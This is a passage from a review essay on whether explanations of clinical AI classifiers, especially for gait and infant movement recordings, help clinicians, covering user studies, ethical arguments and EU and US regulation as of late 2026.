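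The graph shows when the output was high, but not why. The clinicians found the fist themselves, and the networks may have responded to something else in the same seconds. Sporsem and colleagues warn of an "illusion of understanding", in which clinicians come to believe that the system reasons as they do. When its output differs from their judgment, they may then assume they missed something.

The eighth infant shows how this could happen. The system put the risk at 76%, while the clinicians had judged it to be low. The lead clinician's first thought was "what did I miss?" She watched the video again and scored the infant's movements with a standard assessment, and the infant did not do very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but decided to monitor the child more closely. Sporsem and colleagues don't report whether the child later developed cerebral palsy, so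 the system may have helped or may have raised a false alarm.

To protect the infants, the team revealed each prediction only after the clinicians had decided on further treatment. The study therefore can't show how the system would affect a first decision. Two of its authors were also informants, and the hospital, the university and one of the authors may profit if the system reaches the market.

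### Therapists with right and wrong advice

Appropriate reliance means following a model's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. To measure this, researchers have to include wrong advice and report those results separately. Lee and Chew (2023) did this with movement data in *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*.

Seven therapists and ten laypeople watched videos of stroke survivors raising a hand to the mouth, as if drinking. They judged whether the arm moved far enough and whether the person compensated with other joints, for example by leaning back. They also saw a neural network's assessment with one of two explanations. The first used SHAP to pick the three most influential features and compared them between the patient's affected and unaffected arms. The second, a counterfactual explanation, described how the features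 would have to change for the network to give a different score.

With either explanation, people made better assessments than they did alone when the advice was right, and worse ones when it was wrong. The table shows the change in their F1 score, in points, and how much the two groups together said they trusted each version of the system.

| Explanation | Therapists, wrong advice | Laypeople, wrong advice | Reported trust (out of 100) |
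|---|---|---|---|
| Influential features | −8.6 | −18.0 | 73.8 |
| Counterfactual | −2.8 | −14.0 | 45.2 |

Participants trusted the version with influential features more, and that version did more harm when the advice was wrong. Only three of the eight pieces of advice were right, so the lower trust score better matched the system's accuracy. An earlier study, *Opportunities of a Machine Learning-based Decision Support System for Stroke Rehabilitation Assessment* (2020), reported that feature explanations and similar displays increased trust among seven therapists, and presented this as an advantage.

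The counterfactual explanations may have made people more discerning, or just more sceptical of everything. People also improved when the advice was right, which counts against pure scepticism. But scepticism helps when a system is wrong five times out of eight, and the same network did much better when Lee and Chew tested it on their full set of patients. The comparison is also with unaided judgement, so it doesn't separate the effect of an explanation from that of the advice. With seven therapists, one or two people could account for the difference between −8.6 and −2.8.

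### What a higher trust score means

In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) used a trust questionnaire to compare three types of explanation for a model that predicts whether a hospital patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. The model uses measurements over time, such as heart rate and blood pressure, so the study is more relevant to movement recordings than most.

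In one experiment, 39 nurses and physicians reviewed five artificial patient cases. Each case came with three explanations of the model's prediction: an attribution computed by integrated gradients, a counterfactual, and a rule listing the conditions behind the prediction. After each explanation, participants rated from −2 to 2 whether it had increased their trust in the model's predictions. The average rating was 0.54 for attributions, 0.37 for counterfactuals and 0.30 for rules. When asked again at the end about each type in general, participants still rated attributions highest, but the differences were no longer statistically significant (p = 0.059).

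Attributions also changed participants' views of the patients the most. Before and after each explanation, participants ranked the five measurements they considered most important. They changed an average of 0.81 places in the ranking after an attribution, compared with 0.68 after a rule and 0.54 after a counterfactual.

Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should prioritize attributions. Their study supports this if the aim is to please clinicians or change their minds, but it can't show that the changes were for the better. The model rated all five patients as high-risk, and an expert had checked that they would also look high-risk to a clinician, so participants had no false alarms or missed patients to catch. The study also had no comparison group without explanations, and asking people whether an explanation has increased their trust may encourage them to say yes. Brown and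 colleagues caution that explanations of wrong predictions have led to poorer decisions in earlier research.

Some researchers record how often people follow a model's advice instead of using questionnaires. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), a study outside medicine, did this and found that counterfactual explanations with ranges of values made people rely on a model more. The effect disappeared when the researchers hid important features from the participants. Greater reliance is not necessarily appropriate, because the extra advice that people follow may be wrong.

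### The neurosurgeons and 50 other studies

Medical imaging has the largest body of experiments. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, 37 of them with attribution methods. The median study had ten clinicians, and the reviewers rated about 60% of the studies at high risk of bias. The table shows how many studies reported each kind of effect.

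| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | None | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Decisions or diagnostic accuracy | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety when the AI is wrong | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The second row includes studies in which the AI's prediction helped and the explanation added little, so it is less encouraging than it looks. In one, a trial by Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024), 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% after seeing an AI prediction and 88.5% after also seeing a SmoothGrad map. The last increase was not statistically significant, and amounts to seven of 875 readings if every surgeon graded every scan.

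Surgeons always saw the map last, so even this small gain might come from having another chance to think. Of the decisions they changed because of the map, 31% changed for the worse. SmoothGrad also did best on faithfulness in the heartbeat study by Arends and colleagues but failed their randomisation check, so it is hard to say whether a better map would have helped more.

Average accuracy can also make explanations look better than they are. Suppose an explanation makes clinicians 5 percentage points more likely to agree with the AI, both when the AI is right and when it is wrong. If the AI is right 90% of the time and the task has two possible answers, the clinicians' average accuracy rises by 4 points (0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 5). Researchers could report that the explanation improved diagnosis, although the clinicians had become worse at catching the AI's errors. With an AI that is right 70%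 of the time, the same explanation would add only 2 points.

The few studies that separate right and wrong advice give more reason for concern. Ud Din and colleagues describe an experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023) in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Heatmaps, with or without numbers, did not make the radiologists less likely to follow wrong suggestions. The researchers had drawn the heatmaps by hand, so a flaw in an attribution method can't explain the result. In a study with six clinicians, explanations raised confidence in wrong predictions as well as right ones.

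More detailed explanations can also do harm. Rezaeian and colleagues (2025) gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of an AI's breast cancer assessments, from a confidence score to maps of the tumour's location. The clinicians made less accurate diagnoses with the detailed versions than with the AI's assessment alone, and their trust hardly changed. Clinicians may also overestimate how well they understand explanations, as 27 ophthalmologists often did in another study.

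The review doesn't cover movement recordings or other time series. If maps rarely help radiologists catch errors, they probably don't work much better for gait clinicians, whose curves contain no object to check the map against, but nobody has tested this directly.

### When the explanation and the advice disagree

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a bad model. Hospital clinicians diagnosed written cases of acute respiratory failure with advice from an AI model, which the researchers had deliberately biased in some cases. The biased advice made the clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and image explanations that could have exposed the bias did not significantly reduce this loss of accuracy. The experiment tested how people respond to bad advice, which may have changed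 less since 2023 than AI models have.

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) examined when explanations help and when they mislead. Eighty-five doctors and medical students, all with some training but none specialist radiologists, each assessed 80 chest X-rays. An AI suggested one finding per image, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. Each participant saw 20 images with no explanation, 20 with a Grad-CAM map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both.

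Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was medically correct. Their ratings are closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. The researchers then divided the explanations into a better and a worse half, which gives four situations:

| | AI advice is right | AI advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Better explanation | It supports good advice | It makes bad advice convincing |
| Worse explanation | It casts doubt on good advice | It exposes the error |

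Across all images, accuracy did not differ significantly between the types of explanation, because gains and losses cancelled out. When a better explanation came with correct advice or a worse one with wrong advice, a map and text together raised accuracy by about 4 to 6 percentage points compared with no explanation (the paper gives both figures). When a better explanation came with wrong advice or a worse one with correct advice, maps alone lowered accuracy by 4.9 points.

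These are the same situations as in the example with 1,000 patients. The 105 wrong predictions with plausible maps would mislead the clinician, and the 85 right ones with implausible maps would cause needless doubt. Whether maps help overall depends on how often plausible maps accompany right predictions and implausible maps accompany wrong ones. Kayser and colleagues found that wrong advice usually came with worse explanations. However, they chose images so that explanations of every quality were about equally common, which may have made mismatches more frequent than in a hospital. In practice, the overall effect could be positive, or negative if maps of wrong predictions are mostly convincing.

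When the AI's advice was wrong, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with text alone than with maps alone, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. Yet they liked text best and maps least, ranking maps slightly below no explanation. They also thought the AI was less accurate with maps than with text, although the model was the same.

This doesn't contradict the results of Brown and colleagues, whose attributions were short lists of familiar measurements with numbers. A clinician may trust "high respiratory rate" more easily than a coloured area over a lung. An attribution map for a gait curve probably falls between the two, since it highlights a known joint but doesn't show what was wrong with its movement.

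### Studies in which explanations helped

Several experiments in the imaging review found that explanations improved decisions. Cabitza and colleagues (2024) showed 16 clinicians similar cases instead of a heatmap, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In a 2025 study with ten clinicians, Cabitza's group presented evidence both for and against a diagnosis. The clinicians were more accurate than with a single recommendation, and their trust better matched the AI's reliability. These are the two studies in the review that found a positive effect on safety. In both, clinicians had to compare alternatives, whereas they can take in a heatmap at a glance.

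In one study of prostate MRI, ten radiologists found attribution maps hard to understand and of no clinical use, mainly because the maps highlighted the wrong places. In another, seven radiologists scored prostate scans more accurately with explanations that named the features they normally look for. The studies also differed in other ways, so they are weak evidence at best that the type of explanation made the difference.

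Whether the advice is correct also matters. Kayser and colleagues mention a 2023 experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which visual explanations helped doctors who were not specialists in reading X-rays. The paper's title attributes the benefit to *correct* explainable advice. Such doctors have the most to gain from being persuaded by correct advice, but they may also be the least able to resist wrong advice. In Lee and Chew's study, wrong advice reduced laypeople's accuracy far more than therapists'.

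Movement researchers have begun to try explanations based on similar cases. Lee, Ng and colleagues (2024) built a system that shows health professionals the training examples closest to a stroke patient's exercise, to reduce reliance on wrong advice. For gait, such a system could show a clinician the most similar strides in the database and the diagnoses of the people who made them. The clinician could then watch those people walk and judge whether the resemblance is meaningful. But if the database contains mostly young healthy people and old patients, the closest match for a slow, healthy 75-year-old will probably be a patient, and the comparison will seem to confirm a false alarm. Showing each person's age and walking speed next to the match would give the clinician a chance to notice this problem.

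## Arguments for and against requiring explanations

Explanations rarely seem to help clinicians catch a classifier's errors, so improving decisions is a weak reason to require them. But a doctor who tells parents that their baby is at high risk of cerebral palsy may still owe them an explanation, and a hospital that missed the condition may owe them an account of what went wrong. Some doctors and philosophers therefore want to bar classifiers from informing decisions about patients unless their predictions come with explanations. Others believe such a rule would keep accurate tools away from patients with little benefit.

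Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 papers from 25 journals on whether clinical AI needs to be explainable and found neither a consensus nor a trend. They name Floridi and London as the figureheads of the debate. Floridi wants to add explicability to the four traditional principles of medical ethics (autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and justice), while London puts accuracy first.

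People also disagree about what counts as an explanation. *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Amann, Blasimme and colleagues, 2020), which favours a requirement, distinguishes two levels. A first-level explanation, such as a ranking of inputs by importance, describes how a system reaches its conclusions in general. A second-level explanation, such as an attribution map of one patient's stride, covers a single prediction. Laboratory tests have only the first level, because chemists know which reactions produce a result but can't explain an individual result. Requiring a map for every patient would therefore be stricter than the rules for blood tests.

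### Justifying and contesting advice

For clinicians, Amann and colleagues argue roughly as follows:

1. Every classifier makes errors, even after thorough testing. Some are random, and others arise because the training data did not represent all patients.
2. A clinician who disagrees with a prediction has to find out which side is wrong.
3. Accuracy figures can't settle this, because they describe groups.
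4. An explanation can, because it shows which factors led to the prediction.
5. Clinical decision support therefore needs explanations.

The fourth step is the doubtful one. Amann and colleagues concede that explanations mostly help with systematic errors, since random ones are much harder to identify. A gait classifier that flags slow walkers makes a systematic error, and a clinician who saw long stride times at the top of the list of attributions would have a reason to doubt it. But in the experiments with radiologists and other clinicians, people often followed wrong advice even when it came with an explanation.

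A clinician can also contest a prediction without knowing how the classifier reached it. Blackman and Veerapen object that many arguments for a requirement treat the use of AI as if it meant using nothing else. A neurologist who doubts an output of "Parkinson's disease" can test for stiffness and tremor, or watch the patient walk again. This reply is weaker in a busy clinic. Amann and colleagues warn that doctors rarely have time to work out why they disagree with a system and may follow it to avoid blame. (They would need time to study an attribution map, too.)

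The argument about patients is based on consent. In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, Bjerring and Busch expect that AI systems will become more accurate than doctors and that doctors will then have a professional obligation to follow them. If nobody can explain how a system reached its conclusion, the doctor has no reasons to give the patient. Amann and colleagues add that a system may reflect values the patient doesn't share, for example if it prioritizes survival when the patient cares more about avoiding suffering.

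Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, reply that the problem in such cases is the patient's lack of choice. A system that listed several treatments with their risks would leave the decision to the patient, even if nobody could follow its calculations. A movement classifier usually doesn't recommend treatment, but setting its threshold involves a value judgement. With a lower threshold, clinicians find more infants with cerebral palsy but also alarm more parents of healthy infants. Parents may have views on that trade-off, which attribution maps don't show. Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, argue more generally that current concepts of explainability can't accommodate patients' interests.

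Blackman and Veerapen also compare opaque AI with idiopathic diagnoses, in which doctors don't know what caused the condition. Most Parkinson's disease is idiopathic, and patients can still consent to treatment. But a neurologist can tell the patient which signs led to the diagnosis, such as slowness and stiffness. If the diagnosis came only from an opaque classifier, the patient would not have that information. Consent is therefore a good argument against letting such a classifier diagnose alone, which Blackman and Veerapen also oppose, but a much weaker argument against letting it prompt an examination.

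### Explaining harm afterwards

A recent argument for requiring explanations concerns what happens after a mistake. Ibrahim and Hudson (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care*, imagine a 58-year-old woman who arrives at an emergency department lethargic and mildly confused. An AI system rates her risk of sepsis as low, staff prioritize other patients, and she goes into septic shock. A review finds that she takes beta blockers, which slow the heart and had dampened the rapid pulse that the model relied on heavily. Nobody can find out why the model gave little weight to her confusion, and the vendor refuses to disclose how it works.

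UK law requires health-care providers to be open with patients after such harm. Ibrahim and Hudson argue that clinicians must also be able to say how they reached a decision, and that an opaque system prevents this by design. They consider ordinary medical uncertainty different because investigators can still question the doctors and retrace their reasoning. They conclude that a high-risk system needs an explanation with three parts: the main features behind the output, the reasoning in medical terms, and the known limits or error rates for similar patients.

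In their own example, the review found the beta blockers without such an explanation. Testing gives error rates for similar patients, and a hospital could address the vendor's secrecy in the purchase contract. It is harder to establish how much the confusion affected the output, but investigators with access to the model could run it again with a faster pulse, or without the confusion, and compare the outputs.

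In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) doubt that post-hoc explanations would help. An explanation that only approximates the model can obscure the source of a mistake, and many systems consist of several opaque parts. The infant cerebral palsy system, for instance, combines a tracker with seventy networks. If the tracker misplaced a wrist, a map of the networks would not distinguish the error from real movement.

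Ibrahim and Hudson share some of this doubt. They warn that SHAP and LIME can be unstable, unfaithful to the model or open to manipulation, but would accept these methods for moderate-risk tools such as programs that monitor chronic disease. They demand a more robust method for high-risk tools but don't name one. Taken literally, their rule would probably keep most deep networks out of emergency care for now.

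### The drug analogy

According to Blackman and Veerapen, London argues against requiring explanations. Doctors often can't say what causes a disease or how a treatment works, he argues, and careful tests of whether something works tend to be more reliable than theories about why it does. A less accurate tool also leaves more patients with a wrong diagnosis. He concludes that hospitals should choose the tool that performs best in testing, whether or not anyone can explain it.

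People who argue against requiring explanations usually point to drugs such as paracetamol and lithium, which doctors prescribe although nobody fully understands how they work. Plausible explanations have also led to harm. For decades, surgeons performed radical mastectomies because of a theory about how breast cancer spreads, until trials showed that less drastic operations worked as well.

But a hospital can learn more about its own patients from a drug trial than from a classifier's test. The tablet is the same in every hospital, whereas a movement classifier may receive recordings from a different camera, floor or version of the tracking software, and its developer may update the classifier itself. Critics whom Blackman and Veerapen quote make this point about machine learning generally. They describe a model for diabetic eye disease that had outperformed specialists during its development,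 but in a Thai hospital, poor lighting made many of the images unusable. That problem was at least obvious, but a gait classifier might produce a confident output from a badly tracked heel.

Patients also differ between clinics. This affects drugs too, but a classifier may depend on which healthy people were in its training data. If it separated patients from controls mainly by walking speed, it could do well in a second hospital where the controls walk just as fast, then fail in an orthopaedic clinic, where nearly everyone walks slowly.

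These differences weaken the analogy, but they don't by themselves support a requirement for explanations. Blackman and Veerapen argue that poor transfer is a fault of the model and its training data. Clinicians can check for it by comparing their patient with the people in that data, and a sensible-looking explanation can accompany a wrong output. Retesting in each new setting is the obvious remedy, but small clinics may see too few patients for that. It then helps to know what the classifier relies on, because this suggests where it will fail. In the gait audits, simple baselines and altered inputs were more reliable than attributions for finding out what the classifier relied on.

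Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reject the drug analogy for another reason. They compare AI with radiography machines, which only trained specialists may operate, because someone has to recognise how the machine can fail. The comparison is apt, but it gives less support for requiring explanations than they want. A radiographer knows in general what blurs an image but doesn't receive an explanation of each image. The equivalent for a gait classifier would be training users in how loose clothing or a badly placed sensor affects the output.

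Cinà and colleagues also argue that a hospital need not choose between trials and explanations. Trials are slow and expensive, often fail, and may involve patients unlike those in ordinary clinics. Explanations could help developers discard implausible models before a trial begins, which would save money if implausible maps reliably indicated a bad model. But the two gait experts who looked at maps of correct predictions found about half of them suspicious, so screening by plausibility could also discard sound models.

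### Reliability as a ground for trust

Durán and Jongsma offer a theory of why testing can be enough. They call it computational reliabilism: people may trust a result if it comes from a process that produces trustworthy results most of the time. They name four kinds of evidence that a process is reliable:

- verification and validation, which compare outputs with known solutions and experimental data
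- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result depends on some arbitrary feature of the model
- a history of successful and unsuccessful use
- expert knowledge

They also argue that explanations can't do this job. Suppose a hospital uses a second algorithm to produce heatmaps of an opaque classifier. The second algorithm is opaque too, so the hospital still needs a reason to believe that the heatmaps show how the classifier works.

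If an opaque classifier deserves trust because it has repeatedly passed accuracy tests, then an opaque attribution method that has repeatedly passed faithfulness tests on gait classifiers deserves trust too. But few studies have run those faithfulness tests, and the results so far are mixed. Durán and Jongsma write that their theory doesn't require transparency, but later call it "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability. These two statements are hard to reconcile.

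Few movement classifiers would merit much trust under the four criteria. Most have had only internal validation, few have been tested for robustness, and they have almost no history of clinical use. A classifier also has to be reliable for the type of patient being assessed. The infant system missed most of the infants with one-sided cerebral palsy, so its overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well it works for a baby with weakness on one side.

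Durán and Jongsma emphasise that a reliable prediction doesn't determine what to do. They describe an algorithm that predicts a dangerous infection in premature babies. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once and others would wait for symptoms, both for the sake of safety. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) stress the difference between being justified in believing a result and being justified in acting on it, and still see reason to fear such algorithms. The difference is real, but an attribution map wouldn't remove it, because the choice between early treatment and waiting depends on side effects, the risks of delay and the parents' wishes, none of which appear in the map.

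In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma add that trust comes in degrees and that other evidence, such as estimates of a model's uncertainty, can count toward it. They also say doctors must still be able to judge whether an output is reasonable and understand the input data and its quality. For a movement classifier, checking the input data is probably more useful than a heatmap. If the tracked skeleton is drawn over the video, a clinician can notice, for example, that the left heel is in the wrong place.

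### False reassurance

Babic and colleagues think explanations can leave users worse off. A post-hoc explanation may not give the actual reasons for a prediction, and a tiny change in the input may produce a very different explanation. Users still feel that they understand the model, which Babic and colleagues call "ersatz understanding". Requiring explanations could also exclude accurate models that are hard to approximate. They conclude that regulators should look at how a device performs when its intended users operate it, with clinical trials for at least some higher-risk devices.

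In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) similarly argue that explanations can fail in ways that cause problems for decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorous internal and external validation instead.

Cinà and colleagues reply that every technology can fail and that users need training. They argue that researchers often misunderstand p-values, but that this is not a good reason to abandon significance tests. This comparison only covers cases where readers misunderstand a correct result. An attribution map may itself be wrong about the model, and training clinicians to read it wouldn't help.

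Their other, better reply is that much of the criticism concerns images, where a highlighted pixel means nothing on its own. In a health record, "high glucose" has a clear meaning, and a clinician can judge whether it makes sense as a reason for the prediction. Summary measures of gait, such as step length, can be judged in the same way. A highlighted stretch of a knee curve is more ambiguous, because it may refer to range, speed or timing.

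The two sides are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Cinà and colleagues accept that explanation methods may not yet be mature enough for a strict requirement. They propose letting developers use these methods and asking them to justify their choice of method. Babic and colleagues accept post-hoc explanations in research, where a wrong hypothesis can be tested. They also want interpretable models for decisions about fairness, such as who gets one of a few dialysis machines, even if those models are somewhat less accurate.

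Babic and colleagues suggest letting users request outputs for altered inputs as another way to give them insight. Gait clinics could do this without special software. A clinician who suspects that a classifier is reacting to slowness could ask the patient to walk again, a little faster, and see whether the output changes.

### Interpretable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions rather than use opaque models with post-hoc explanations. Her main reasons are that explanations of opaque models are unreliable or leave out too much, and that an interpretable model is often just as accurate.

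In one of Rudin's examples, the maps for the classes "Siberian husky" and "flute" are nearly the same, like the cat and spaniel maps described earlier. She therefore objects to showing explanations only for the correct class, which some gait studies do.

She also argues that explanations "must be wrong", because one that matched the model perfectly would be the model. This is too strong, because an explanation has to be incomplete but can still be correct about what it covers. The attributions for the earlier three-input model, for example, were exact, although they described one patient and not the whole formula. Incompleteness is still a serious problem if the reader doesn't know what is missing.

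An interpretable model has to be short enough to read, and Rudin shows how to build this into training. For models such as rule lists and decision trees, the program looks for the one with the lowest value of

share of training cases misclassified + λ · size

Size is the number of conditions or leaves, and λ is the extra error a developer would accept to remove one. With λ = 0.01, a gait model with five conditions and a 12% error rate scores 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.17. One with three conditions and a 13% error rate scores 0.13 + 0.03 = 0.16, so the program selects the shorter model. Finding the best model is computationally hard, which is one reason developers often don't try.

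Rudin uses the Rashomon set, the set of all models that perform nearly as well as the best one, to explain why a simple model should be as accurate as a deep network. With limited data, this set is often large and varied, so it probably includes a simple model. The argument applies mainly to data with meaningful features, such as step length, which most video-based gait studies use.

The movement studies give mixed evidence on whether neural networks are more accurate than other models. On freezing of gait, a linear model did about as well as the network, though it wasn't a short model, since it used 303 inputs. On infant videos, the networks were far more accurate than an older method with hand-picked features. Rudin could answer that one older method doesn't show how accurate an interpretable model would be if researchers made a determined attempt to build one. She acknowledges that deep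 learning has brought major gains in computer vision, and recommends networks that classify an image by its similarity to typical examples.

An interpretable classifier would not make the whole video system interpretable. A clinician could follow every rule of the classifier and still not know why the tracker put the ankle where it did. Readable rules can also contain shortcuts. A decision tree that refers everyone who walks below a certain speed will flag many healthy older people, although someone reading the tree can at least see this and object.

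Rudin considers two possible rules. The stricter one would ban an opaque model from high-stakes use if an interpretable model performed equally well. The milder one would require developers to report how accurate interpretable models were on the same task. The stricter rule would be hard to apply to movement classifiers because their test sets are so small. For example, the confidence interval for the infant system's sensitivity was so wide that the sensitivities of many quite different models would fall inside it. Someone would have to decide whether an unclear comparison counts for or against the opaque model. The milder rule avoids that decision, takes little work to follow and would have immediately shown how small the freezing network's advantage was.

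### Four purposes

People who argue about explanations often have different users in mind. Arbelaez Ossa, Starke and colleagues (2022), in *Re-focusing explainability in medicine*, propose minimal standards that reflect the needs of different groups, and Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, discusses four different types of decision support case by case. For movement classifiers, at least four purposes need separate arguments:

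| Purpose | Main user | What the explanation must do | What else could do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Developer | Suggest a fault worth testing | Demographic baselines, altered recordings |
| Approval | Regulator or hospital | Show where the classifier is likely to fail | Tests in other clinics and patient groups |
| Bedside decision | Clinician | Help to tell right predictions from wrong ones | A second examination, similar cases |
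| Accountability | Patient or investigator | Give a true account of one past decision | Stored recordings, rerunning the model |

The strongest argument for explanations is that they help developers debug models. Amann and colleagues describe an X-ray model that had learned to recognise the machine used for high-risk patients. A map that points to such a cue can save a developer months, while a wrong map takes only an afternoon to check. A clinician who acts on a wrong map may harm a patient, and cannot check it by retraining the model or altering a thousand recordings. Amann and colleagues note that explanations for developers have different requirements from those for doctors and patients.

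To approve a classifier, a regulator has to judge its performance across many patients. A general account of what the classifier relies on can show which groups to test, such as healthy people who walk slowly, but maps of individual patients add little. Even a classifier that deserves approval makes errors, and a clinician can't tell from the approval which predictions are wrong.

Bedside explanations have to work within minutes, before anyone knows the diagnosis. Explanations for accountability are needed later, when the diagnosis is often clear and investigators have time for experiments. If the hospital has kept the recording, software version, threshold and output, and not just a screenshot of the map, investigators can correct a misplaced joint or change the walking speed and run the classifier again. They can then tell the family what would have changed the prediction, even if the clinician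 never saw a map.

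## What regulators require and what evidence approved tools provide

As of early December 2026, none of the main laws on medical software in the European Union, the United States or the United Kingdom requires an attribution map. EU law comes closest. It will require developers to make high-risk systems interpretable, but it does not specify how.

### The European Union

Two laws apply to a movement classifier sold in the EU. The older one, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), covers medical devices. It puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa, or in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. A notified body (an independent organisation that governments authorise to check products) must assess any device in class IIa or above before it goes on sale.

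The other law is the AI Act of 2024. It classes an AI system that is itself a medical device as high-risk if device law requires an outside body, called a notified body, to assess it. Almost any classifier sold to support diagnosis would therefore be high-risk. Developers don't need a second approval, because the notified body checks the AI Act's requirements during the device assessment.

*Article 13*, the European Commission's current text of the Act's transparency rule, comes closest to requiring explanations. Developers must make a high-risk system transparent enough for the hospitals that use it "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions must state the system's accuracy, what could lower it and, when appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups of people. But they need to describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable",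 which suggests that a system without this ability can still be lawful.

A strict reading of "interpret" requires the clinician to know what in the video produced a risk of 8%. A looser reading requires the clinician to know how often infants with that result turn out to have cerebral palsy, much as doctors interpret a blood test. The looser reading fits the list of required information better, since most of the list concerns performance and limits.

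The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires that staff be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output and overrule it. It mentions "interpretation tools" only as an example of what to take into account. Staff must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A heatmap that helps with interpretation could make this bias worse, since in some of the experiments with clinicians, explanations made people more confident in wrong predictions.

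The right to an explanation in the European Commission's *Article 86* gives patients little. It covers only the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, which include emergency triage but not diagnostic devices in general. Where it applies, the hospital has to explain only the role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision. It could do this by telling the parents that a high score led to an examination and what the examination found.

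AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, notes that Article 86 applies only where data protection law doesn't already give a right to an explanation. That law entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of decisions made solely by automated means. In February 2025, in a case about a credit check, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that providing a complex formula isn't enough. It suggested telling the person how different data would have changed the result. For a movement classifier, the equivalent would be showing how an altered recording would have changed the prediction, rather than providing a heatmap.

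This right probably doesn't arise when a clinician examines the infant and makes the decision, but it might if clinicians follow the score almost automatically. In a 2023 case, the same court treated a credit score as an automated decision because lenders relied on it heavily.

### Postponed duties and a possible exit

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them by a year, to 2 August 2028, for medical devices and other regulated products, and to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. A classifier already on the market by the relevant date doesn't have to meet them until its design changes significantly. If it is intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, the developer and the hospital have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

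One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. Developers who follow the official standards can presume that they comply with the law. But the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Developers therefore don't yet have an official test of whether an output is interpretable enough.

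The Commission may also narrow these duties before they take effect. It has until August 2027 to specify where device law already gives equivalent protection, and it can limit the AI Act's requirements in those areas, including those on transparency and oversight.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would make a bigger change by moving medical devices to Section B of the AI Act's list of product laws. Articles 13 and 14 don't apply directly to products in Section B, although lawmakers can write similar requirements into the product law. CPME (2026), which represents European doctors, called for stable legislation and more guidance within the existing framework.

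The July 2026 amendments moved only machinery to Section B, so medical devices remain under the full duties for now. Parliament's health committee has since backed a device reform that largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports that the full Parliament will vote in December. Parliament and the member states would still have to agree on a final text.

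### The United States

In 2016, the US Congress exempted some clinical decision support software from regulation as a medical device, provided that it meets four criteria. The fourth, as worded in Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software*, is that the software must enable a professional "to independently review the basis for the recommendations" rather than rely primarily on them. This resembles a demand for explanations, but it is only a condition of the exemption.

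The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends describing the software rather than providing an attribution map. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the software or its labelling should identify the intended use, the patients it is for and the inputs it needs, and describe in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm. This information concerns the system in general, so it belongs to what Amann and colleagues call first-level explanation.

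Most movement classifiers can't use the exemption. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the first criterion rules out software that analyses a medical image or a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system. A video filmed to assess a baby's movements almost certainly counts as a medical image, and readings from an accelerometer or a pressure insole worn for a gait assessment are signals. Software that analyses these remains a device, however good its explanations are. A tool that used only the patient's age and a walking speed typed in by a physiotherapist might meet the first criterion, and the fourth would then matter.

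The latest guidance is the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January to replace a version from 6 January. The FDA's commissioner presented the January revision as a way to cut regulation and promote innovation in AI, although Gonzalez and Newberger note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) that the guidance doesn't specifically mention AI. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says it keeps many existing policies and is not a fundamental deregulatory shift. The FDA can't remove the first criterion through guidance, because Congress wrote it into the statute.

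### The United Kingdom and the joint principles

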